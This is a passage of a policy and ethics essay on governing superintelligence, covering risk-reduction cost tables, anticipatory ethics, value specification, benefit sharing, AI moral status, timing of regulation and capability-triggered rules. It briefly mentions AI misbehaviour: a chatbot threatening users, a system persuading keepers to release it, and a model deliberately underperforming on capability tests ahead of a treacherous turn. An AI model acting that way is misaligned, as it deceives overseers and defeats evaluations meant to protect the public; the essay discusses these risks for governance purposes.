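The table gives the smallest cut in risk that would justify measures of different costs, with each life valued at $14.2 million and no discounting. The middle column counts only living Americans, and the last counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Cost of the measure | Cut needed if only living Americans count | Cut needed if 10¹⁶ future lives count |
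|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 14 trillion |
| $400 billion | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 360 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 140 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 480 | 1 in 14 billion |

People can support a measure that achieves the cut in the middle column without settling the dispute over fanaticism. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5 percent risk by 2070 is far above this range. If a pause cost Americans $1 trillion, including any benefits it delayed, it would have to remove only about one part in 240 of that risk. Someone could still oppose the pause because it might achieve nothing or make matters worse, but they couldn't fairly compare its supporters to Pascal handing his wallet to a mugger who promises him a vast reward.

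The first disagreement between the two columns is over the value of future generations, not over tiny probabilities. A $10 trillion programme that cut the risk by one in 5,000 would fail the American test but easily pass the long-term one, and people ordinarily act on risks of about that size. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year, and people wear seat belts to lower that risk. Fanaticism becomes the main issue when the cut is one in many millions or less and the cost is still large. An example would be a government spending $400 billion to reduce the risk by Bostrom's 10⁻⁸, a cut worth about $48 million on the American count.

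If the entire risk from superintelligence were one in a billion, removing it would be worth less than $5 million to living Americans. That amount might pay a few researchers for several years.

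## What ethics can settle before such systems exist

Paying a few researchers is worthwhile only if they can learn something useful about systems that nobody has built. Ethicists usually study an existing case, such as a patient or a product on sale, but someone writing about superintelligence has to imagine one. Long before ChatGPT appeared, philosophers argued about whether this is a sensible way to work, mostly when discussing nanotechnology and drugs or implants that might enhance human abilities.

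### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that writers on nanotechnology start with a possibility and end with a demand. In one of his examples, withholding a treatment for ageing might amount to murder if people could ever conquer ageing, but it doesn't follow that anyone who questions such research today is complicit in murder. That conclusion drops the "if", although nobody has shown that a cure is any closer.

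Nordmann contrasted this with climate change. People first checked that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He also thought ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, which can change a patient's mood as soon as it is switched on.

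Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption and should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it meant equal probability. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out is no evidence that it will happen, but Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which requires much less than an even chance. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", and 19 years later Anthropic reports that its models write most of its code. Human-level AI may still not arrive by 2050, but it is no longer too far-fetched to discuss.

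The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation is not the real issue. She thought ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, which can include preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be terrible enough. An ethicist who considered only likely events would also have little to tell scientists about which futures to aim for. This answers the complaint about scarce attention, but not the complaint that the "if" vanishes. Roache's approach depends on honest estimates of probability, and writers distort those when they make a remote possibility sound imminent.

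How much realism a thought experiment needs depends on its purpose. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts unrealistic examples as tests of moral principles that are supposed to hold everywhere, but finds them harder to justify in applied ethics. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, gives his own example of a cheap, perfectly safe pill that makes people far more moral. He used it to argue that even such a pill would face huge practical obstacles as a remedy for climate change. That argument doesn't require the pill to be possible, but a legislator deciding how to regulate AI agents needs to know which agents companies could actually build. Rueda therefore distinguishes speculative ethics from anticipatory ethics, which studies a technology's ethical problems before it is built or widely used and combines moral analysis with systematic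 foresight.

### Hazards instead of predictions

Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, defends the anticipatory kind. He thinks a technology especially needs it under four conditions:

1. Progress is rapid.
2. The gap between a research discovery and widespread use could be small.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are very far apart.
4. People have ways to influence the outcome beforehand.

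He argues that AI meets all four conditions, though he calls the second contentious because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. He replies that the software industry can move very fast. By 2010, a new method for predicting what people would click on could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with human cloning. An ethicist can advise a government on whether to allow cloning but can't adjust the process to suit human values, whereas designers can build limits into an AI agent.

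Lazar limits speculation by staying within what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI and institutions. An ethicist who imagines an AI system unlike any that exists can say almost anything about it, and has no way to influence it short of stopping all AI research. One who also imagines a different economy and political system has even less to base claims on.

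Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features of a plausible system would make good or bad outcomes more likely, rather than trying to predict how things will turn out overall. AI agents, for instance, might stall because they are unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass people. Without knowing which will happen, Lazar can still see that capable agents would enter an economy dominated by a few large platform companies. If the company that runs an online marketplace also runs the agents that shop there, it gains power over both buyers and sellers. Designers can reduce this hazard, for example by building agents that answer to their users.

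The method largely avoids Nordmann's objection because its claims remain conditional. But a list of hazards without probabilities is hard to act on. A company that receives a list of 50 has to decide which to fix first, which requires some of the forecasting that Lazar wanted to avoid.

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is the response to algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned early that machine learning could reproduce racial and other biases, proposed remedies and opposed the worst uses. He credits them with keeping the harm so far smaller than their own writings might have led people to fear. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the harm would also be smaller than expected if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. Much of their work also tested software that companies were already selling, so the example is better evidence for acting early than for studying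 systems that don't exist.

### From AI agents to superintelligence

Superintelligence is a harder subject for this method. Lazar discusses it as a kind of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society, with capabilities people can't anticipate in detail. He describes three ways to study it, from least to most ambitious.

The most cautious approach is to look for faults in a developer's own vision of the future. If a company says it will build a safe superintelligence but has no plan for keeping it under democratic control, critics can object now without forecasting anything. A bolder approach is to find the assumptions in existing laws and theories that transformative AI would make false. Contract law, for example, assumes that the people who sign an agreement can't copy themselves afterward. The aim is to prepare a specification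 for later philosophers, who will know more about the technology. The most ambitious approach is to write a moral or political theory for the new world itself. Lazar thinks anyone who tries this should trace how AI would change today's institutions along the way, because simply describing society ten years after the change is much closer to guesswork.

Lazar says the project depends on whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when that happens. He answers yes to both because he sees a real prospect of transformative AI within a decade. If either answer is no, he considers the project neither feasible nor urgent.

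Both answers depend on timing. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2032 can assume that today's companies will build it and today's governments will have to deal with it, but someone who expects it in 2090 can assume neither and has a good reason to work on something else. Lazar's evidence of technical continuity is also weaker than it looks. He points out that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has a similar architecture to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But an ethicist who studied GPT-2 carefully would have had little reason to worry about hundreds of agents jointly breaking into a company. Institutions will not stay the same for long either, since transformative AI would by definition soon change them. Lazar's method should therefore work better for the first effects of superintelligence than for later ones.

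### Writing values down or describing how to find them

Most ethical work on superintelligence has concerned what its builders should want it to value. The simplest approach is direct specification, in which they write down the goal or rules themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why rules about particular actions would fail. The designer of a toaster can picture everything that should happen inside it, but the designers of a general system can't picture every situation it will meet. Even Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, only that they would tend to lead to a win.

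The builders of a general system would similarly have to specify good conduct by its results, for instance by telling the system to avoid harming people. They would then have to define harm in a way that handles cases like a vaccination, which hurts, or an honest diagnosis, which can distress someone for months. A definition that got such cases slightly wrong could lead to the false utopia Bostrom feared.

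Indirect specification instead describes a way of finding the right goal. Bostrom, for example, suggested that people ask a superintelligence what they would think after long reflection with better memories and more intelligence. This approach is attractive because it leaves room for moral progress. A committee that wrote down humanity's values in 1800 might have made slavery permanent, whereas an instruction to follow what its members would have believed after long reflection might have led to abolition.

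But the instruction has to specify whose reflection counts, and people might still disagree even after very long reflection. The philosopher Iason Gabriel therefore argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than to discover the true morality. He considered several ways to find them, including drawing on human rights that many cultures already endorse, asking what principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and voting.

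Knowing everyone's considered views would not be enough. Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups choosing between three futures, in which people enhance themselves, stay as they are, or hand the world over to digital descendants.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enhance | Stay | Hand over |
| B | Stay | Hand over | Enhance |
| C | Hand over | Enhance | Stay |

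Two groups out of three prefer enhancing to staying, two prefer staying to handing over, and two prefer handing over to enhancing. Whichever future the system chooses, a majority would prefer another. Even with complete information about these preferences, the system would still need a rule for combining them. Choosing that rule is a moral decision, and different rules favour different groups.

### Leaving moral questions to the machine

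Because Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than people at moral reasoning, he thought they could leave many moral questions to it.

A hospital with too few kidneys for its patients could use a superintelligence to predict how many years of life each way of allocating them would save, and it should take the prediction into account. But the hospital also has to choose between saving as many years as possible and giving every patient an equal chance. To delegate that choice, its managers must already believe that the question has a correct answer, that the system can find it, and that they may impose it on patients who had no say. Someone who thinks patients should take part in the decision would reject the third belief. Deciding what to delegate is therefore a moral decision. People could ask the system what to delegate, but they would still have to decide whether to take its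 advice.

It would also be hard to tell a wise answer from a faulty one. Suppose the system reports that people would want to stop having children if they thought about it for a thousand years. Either it has discovered something important or it has gone badly wrong, and by assumption the people reading the report are worse judges than the system. Insisting on an argument they can follow might not help, because a system that could talk its keepers into releasing it, as Bostrom feared, could probably make a bad moral argument sound convincing.

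Delegation is safest where people can compare the advice with later results and change course. They can do this with much of ordinary policy, such as how to organise a vaccination programme, but not with permanent choices about humanity's future, where they would most want help.

Bostrom proposed leaving some questions to a superintelligence, but he thought people would have to choose its top goal themselves. He already held that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what it could provide.

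### Sharing the gains and the power

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, tried to develop such conclusions without relying on any one moral theory. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's views, whatever those views are now. If *X* is the importance someone gives economic equality today, and *Y* is the unusual circumstances that superintelligence would create, they look for a simple function *f*ʏ(*X*) that gives the importance equality should have in those circumstances. A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X*, but both may have reason to adjust that value in the same direction.

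They argue, for example, that everyone should receive some of the benefits because everyone would bear some of the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if a superintelligence went wrong. Nobody could compensate her afterwards, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits if things go well. This is a good argument for giving her a share, but receiving one would not mean she had consented to the risk.

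Sharing could also become very cheap. Giving 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times what the whole world produced in 2017. For that to be only 5 percent of world output, the economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, depending on how one compares prices between countries. That growth, about six doublings, would take about 210 years at the past century's rate of roughly one doubling every 35 years, but the economist Robin Hanson has suggested that after human-level AI each doubling could take a year or even a month. A person who opposes a basic income today because of its cost could then support one. In a world that rich, whether the winners gave something would matter much more than exactly how much they gave.

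Some agreements are possible only in advance, because they work like insurance. Suppose that one of two equally rich countries will become 100 times richer, nobody knows which, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to either of them. If the winner keeps its gains, each country can expect to gain the equivalent of 3.3 doublings on average. If they agree to divide their combined wealth equally, each is sure to gain 5.7. Both should sign now, because once the winner is known, it will have no selfish reason to.

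The two countries also have to be uncertain enough about who would win. A country that puts its chance of winning above about 85 percent does better by refusing an equal split. At 90 percent, both it and its rival would still gain from an agreement that gave it 80 percent of the total. Trump's confidence in the American lead therefore makes a generous agreement harder to reach.

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. Bostrom and colleagues therefore favour arrangements that leave individuals with rights and some guaranteed power. But they also want someone to be able to stabilise the world if a failure of cooperation would otherwise destroy it. That might mean intensive global surveillance, or a single authority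 that nobody could challenge.

These aims conflict, and an approach that lets each reader keep their own priorities can't settle the conflict. People would need a legitimate process, meaning one whose decisions even the losers have reason to accept. Sharing the benefits widely would not replace such a process. If a company took control of the world and paid everyone $40,000 a year, people would still depend on its continued goodwill.

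### An aligned system that ends self-government

A superintelligence could threaten democracy even if nobody misused it. Lazar points out that a system could be safe and aligned and still take away people's control over their individual and shared lives. In a hypothetical city, an AI system always produces a better budget than the council. The councillors stop changing it, then stop reading it, and after 20 years nobody in the city knows how to write one. Residents still vote, but their votes no longer affect anything important.

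Democracies already delegate important decisions to central banks and courts. This can be compatible with self-government because the public can understand roughly what these institutions do, argue about it and change the law. Delegating to a superintelligence would be much harder to reverse if people had lost the skills to govern without it. Lazar therefore wants developers to plan for democratic control before they build such a system, because he doesn't expect that control to come about by accident.

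The same problem affects Bostrom's proposal to ask what people would want after long reflection. It gives imaginary, wiser versions of the public authority over actual voters. If the system concluded that voters would eventually favour open borders, for example, it might introduce them against the wishes of nearly everyone alive. A system that explained its conclusion and let voters decide would respect self-government better, though the voters might then make a serious mistake. Ethicists can describe this choice clearly today, but they can't make it for the public.

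### Whether artificial minds would count

An AI system might have moral status, which means that people would have to consider its interests for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two qualities that could give it this status. Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities, including self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. On this account, it would be wrong to hurt a sentient AI system without a strong justification, just as it is wrong to hurt a mouse without one. A system that was also as sapient as a normal adult would have the same moral status as a person.

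"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends two principles. If two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one runs on silicon and the other on neurons, or that engineers designed one of them. Most people accept something like the second principle for humans, since even opponents of cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

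Philosophers can defend these principles now, but the principles don't show whether any particular machine is conscious. Progress in AI hasn't made that easier to determine. A model trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any, so its self-reports are weak evidence of consciousness.

If artificial minds did have moral status, some political rules would stop working. Lazar notes that most moral and political theories assume that people are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, whereas software can copy, merge and divide itself. If every moral person had a vote, an AI system could win an election by making a million copies of itself the night before. But denying votes to all artificial persons would look much like the discrimination that Bostrom and Yudkowsky reject. A government might limit copying instead, but that would restrict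 how some persons reproduce.

Protecting artificial minds could also conflict with safety and profit. Developers test, alter and delete models to keep them under control, and doing this to a sentient system might seriously wrong it. Bostrom and colleagues add that a country with strong protections for digital workers could lose business to countries without such protections. They also want developers to be able to control what happens inside a superintelligence, because some of its internal processes might be bad in themselves. For example, it might simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

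### The 2003 paper and the systems of 2026

Bostrom's 2003 paper allows a rough test of how well this kind of ethics lasts. Companies have not followed his advice to build systems with an explicit top goal. A frontier model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and its developers then train it further by rewarding the behaviour they prefer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents describing how they want their models to behave, but a model follows such a document only as far as training has disposed it to. The same is true of a goal or limit that someone types in, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

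The table sorts Bostrom's ethical conclusions by whether they needed an explicit top goal.

| Conclusion in 2003 | Did it need an explicit top goal? | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system that starts out friendly won't deliberately stop being friendly | Yes | Unsupported for current models, which may have no definite top goal |
| Builders should choose the top goal with the greatest care | Yes, as he put it | Survives in a weaker form, since developers choose what to reward but can't be sure what the model learns |
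| People can ask the system what they really meant | No | Partly confirmed, since models often work out what a badly worded request means |
| People can leave many moral questions to the system | No, but they need to trust its answers | Harder to rely on, because nobody can read a model's aims from its design |
| All humans, and probably many other creatures, should share the benefits | No | Survives |
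| Builders must not make a system that serves only themselves | No | Survives, and is more urgent now that a few companies lead |

The parts of the paper that depended on a particular design held up worst. Its conclusions about who should benefit and who should hold power held up better, because they concern people and would apply to almost any very powerful system. This complicates Lazar's first question. The systems of 2026 are not much like the one Bostrom imagined, yet some of his ethical conclusions still apply to them, so similarity seems to matter less for questions of fairness than for design.

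Bostrom and Yudkowsky's later chapter held up better on design. They warned that it might be nearly impossible to understand why a complicated neural network made a decision, and suggested that some other kinds of machine learning would be easier to inspect. They also said that developers of general AI would have to verify what a system was trying to do, since they couldn't check its behaviour in every situation. Companies chose neural networks anyway, and verifying what a system is trying to do is still very difficult.

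Bostrom's recommendation failed, but it may still have been good advice. If a superintelligence would be safe only with a clear and stable goal, and nobody knows how to give a trained model one, developers could conclude that they shouldn't use trained models to build a superintelligence. But an explicit goal would also make mistakes harder to correct. The 2003 paper can't settle which danger is greater, because Bostrom compared a friendly top goal with an unfriendly one and hardly considered a powerful system that had neither.

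## When to act under uncertainty about timing

Bostrom gave his advice on design early enough for companies to follow it, but before he could know what kind of system they would build. Governments face the same difficulty when they write rules. If they act early, they may regulate the wrong thing, but if they wait until they understand the technology, they may no longer be able to change it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

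David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his claim that while people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow". For example, governments limited car exhaust only after millions of cars were on the road and industries depended on them.

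Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and people have often escaped it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A regulator can predict the effects of a new engine's fumes, for example, without understanding the engine. Other technologies are hard to understand but easy to supervise. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example of his dilemma, yet Chernobyl is the only civilian reactor accident whose radiation killed many people. There were few plants, competent organisations ran most of them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

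Superintelligence shares one of these advantages, because a handful of companies train the most capable models and governments know who they are. But the article lists newly discovered causes of harm and diffuse, poorly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and superintelligence involves both. It also notes that letting controls lag behind a technology works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

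Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A giant AI data centre fits this description. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other approaches: keeping rules flexible, or studying possible futures early, including which rules people living in them would accept. Flexible rules still need someone able to revise them in time.

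### Whether to wait for evidence

The obvious response to uncertainty about timing is to wait. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks. Laws can fail because they come too early. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately.

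Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that waits for evidence is choosing to let developers carry on in the meantime. Those developers also control much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining why. A good safety record can also mislead. Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle exploded in 1986.

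Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but the comparison proves little about superintelligence, because nobody can yet observe one, whereas by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people.

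Their distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does, while process regulation governs how they do it, as a rule on nutrition labels does. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Without such rules, a company may prefer not to know about dangers. Lawyers commonly advise firms against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the document in court.

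Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a public AI institute. The researchers call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That is true of registering a model, but less true of paying outsiders to assess each one. They accept that the information these measures produce might lead to stricter laws, but answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

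The two camps have since moved closer together. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues said that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can't replace this evidence, but they affect how urgent it seems. The best-known forecasts are about different events, and almost none are about superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project predict some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) focuses on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The panel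 considered AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
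| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", which passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |

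The last two rows describe almost the same event, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but their dates are 69 years apart. The researchers' answers evidently depended heavily on wording. The panel's date of 2050 also makes AGI seem nearer than the forecast implies, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 percent chance of that, and an even chance that AGI would then come by 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent.

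The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they would not be proved wrong if a government slowed development. A voter who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive needs a forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts asked the same question contributed about as much to the variation in the panel's forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

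A simple version of the AI Futures method shows how small disagreements about current AI progress can shift a forecast by many months. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. If programmers are now only 1.2 times as fast, it would arrive about a year later. If they are twice as fast but the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, it would arrive in late 2027.

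### How such forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. More recently, many experts have underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts in the field an 8.6 percent chance, of the gold-level result that it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

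The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. It judges that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. This is a good record for a detailed forecast, but the group did the assessment itself, and the dates of the scenario's most important events have not yet arrived. In its earlier forecast, the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and predicted 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

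Survey answers can also be misreported. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers noticed that one question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would say. The report had treated their answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute's AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree about, so the figures in the table need to be read with the same care.

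80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of AGI risk meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 7.3 percent. But a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate that the danger is too small or too distant to justify acting yet.

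### How long preparation takes

An arrival date helps a government decide when to act only if the government also knows how long it needs to prepare. If a system will arrive in ten years, the government can wait to introduce a rule that takes one year, but it has to start within a year on an agency that takes nine years to build.

Suppose that an effective agency takes five years to build. If the government starts in 2027, the agency will be ready in 2032, and if it starts in 2030, in 2035. The three-year delay does the most harm if superintelligence arrives between 2032 and 2035. If it arrives in 2029, either start is too late, although a half-built agency may be better than none. If it arrives in 2060, the agency will be ready either way.

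Someone whose best guess is that superintelligence will arrive in 2050 may still want to start governing it in 2027, because they might reasonably see a 10 percent chance that it arrives between 2032 and 2035. Someone who is confident that it will arrive in 2029 has less reason to build an agency that would take years to become effective, and more reason to want measures that work within months.

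### When early action pays

Whether a 10 percent chance is enough depends on what early action costs and achieves. Suppose that acting early costs 1 unit if it proves unnecessary and brings a net gain of 20 if it proves necessary. If *p* is the probability that it proves necessary, acting early is better on average than doing nothing when

20*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. At 10 percent, the expected net gain is 1.1 units.

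The net gain of 20 is a benefit of 21 minus a cost of 1. The table keeps the benefit at 21 but varies the cost and the chance that the measure works.

| Cost | Chance that it works when needed | Average net gain when needed | Probability of need above which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 4.25 | 19% |
| 5 | 100% | 16 | 24% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 25% | −4.75 | Never |

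A person who puts *p* at 10 percent should take only the first measure. Two people can therefore agree about when superintelligence will arrive but disagree about a pause, because one thinks the pause would work at a cost of 1, while the other thinks it would cost 10 and drive the research abroad.

Governments can often act later instead, which makes acting now harder to justify. Suppose a government could wait until it knew whether the cheap measure was needed and still get 80 percent of the benefit. Acting now would then add only 4.2 units of benefit if the measure was needed, and would waste 1 unit if it wasn't. Early action would be worthwhile only if the probability that the measure was needed exceeded about 19 percent, up from 4.8 percent.

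*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to think late action would achieve much less than this. It argues that the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early action add up. A harm that doubles every six months is 16 times as large after two years, whereas a reporting rule costs about the same each year. The contrast is fair for reporting rules but not for a ban, because the progress a ban prevents can also compound.

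Winter and Bullock think the gains from preparation are so large that governments should spend almost without limit on it, provided this doesn't slow innovation. They write that even if there were a 95 percent chance the money was wasted, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost a thousand times over. That would be true only if the benefit in the successful case were at least 20,000 times the cost. An office costing $10 million a year might achieve that if it prevented a catastrophe. But they require only "some positive impact" in the successful case, and that could be very small.

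### Measures that would be useful anyway

A government can largely avoid the dispute over when superintelligence will arrive by starting with measures that would be useful even if it never did. The table starts with the measures that depend least on believing superintelligence will arrive.

| Measure | Use if superintelligence never comes | Dependence on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Reveals failures in current systems | Very low |
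| Published safety policies and outside audits | Checks whether current models help with hacking or weapons | Low |
| A well-staffed public testing institute | Gives government the expertise to regulate and use ordinary AI | Low |
| Strict rules that start when a stated capability appears | Covers dangerous systems short of superintelligence | Moderate |
| A pause on the largest training runs | Gives defenders some time to prepare for misuse | High |
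| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Almost none | Complete |

Measures that build resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would also rank near the top. The cheapest measures tend to depend least on timing, but there are exceptions. Outside audits, for example, may cost more than a capability-triggered rule that never takes effect.

Most of the laws governments have adopted belong in the first two rows. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risks. Illinois has also adopted a law, SB 315. The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The Sanders–Casar pause uses the same threshold but would stop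 such training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws leave gaps. SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on weaker general protections. After the summer's security incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Winter and Bullock also work, called for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate. He wanted these "in place before the next major incident" (LawAI, 2026).

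A reporting law also needs officials who understand the reports. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so governments can't wait until the danger is obvious to start. An unprepared government might then regulate too harshly and still fail to protect anyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less hopeful about public agencies, because they struggle to hire AI experts and often use outdated computer systems. More funding can help, and Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much as its American counterpart.

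The main objection to building this capacity is that a government might misuse it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that abuses of rights could spread if officials were able to monitor and control people's use of AI in detail. Bullock admits that libertarians may expect a government with these powers to invent reasons to use them. He can't rule out abuse, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. His argument is strongest for powers to collect information about a few large developers, and much weaker for powers over everyone who uses their products.

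### Commitments that wait for a capability

People who disagree about timing could still agree now on a rule that takes effect only once AI reaches a specified capability. The rule would restrict nobody if that capability never appears, and the government wouldn't have to start negotiating from scratch if it appears early.

LawAI's website gives the example of a law against exporting models with certain risky capabilities, which would not apply until AI could check compliance. The checking system would have to classify models with no more than 1 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that such a system existed. LawAI concedes that a Secretary who disliked the law could avoid making that finding.

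Even at 99 percent accuracy, a person would still have to check the models the system flags. If 10 models out of 1,000 have the risky capabilities, the system will on average catch 9.9 of them and wrongly flag 9.9 of the other 990, so half the flagged models would be harmless.

Rules that take effect at a capability threshold have a more serious problem when nobody can measure the capability. METR considers its time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so a rule set to start at 40 hours might never take effect, even if a model had passed that point months earlier. A low score can also mean the testers didn't find the best way to use the model, or the model did worse on purpose, as a system planning a treacherous turn would.

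Late detection matters because officials need time to respond. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours and that horizons double every four months. If testers examine the newest models every six months and the government needs another six months to act, AI could improve for a year, or three doublings, after passing the trigger. The trigger would therefore have to be 5 hours instead of 40. Claude Mythos Preview had passed that level by May 2026, so under these assumptions, delays this long mean that a safe trigger would require immediate action.

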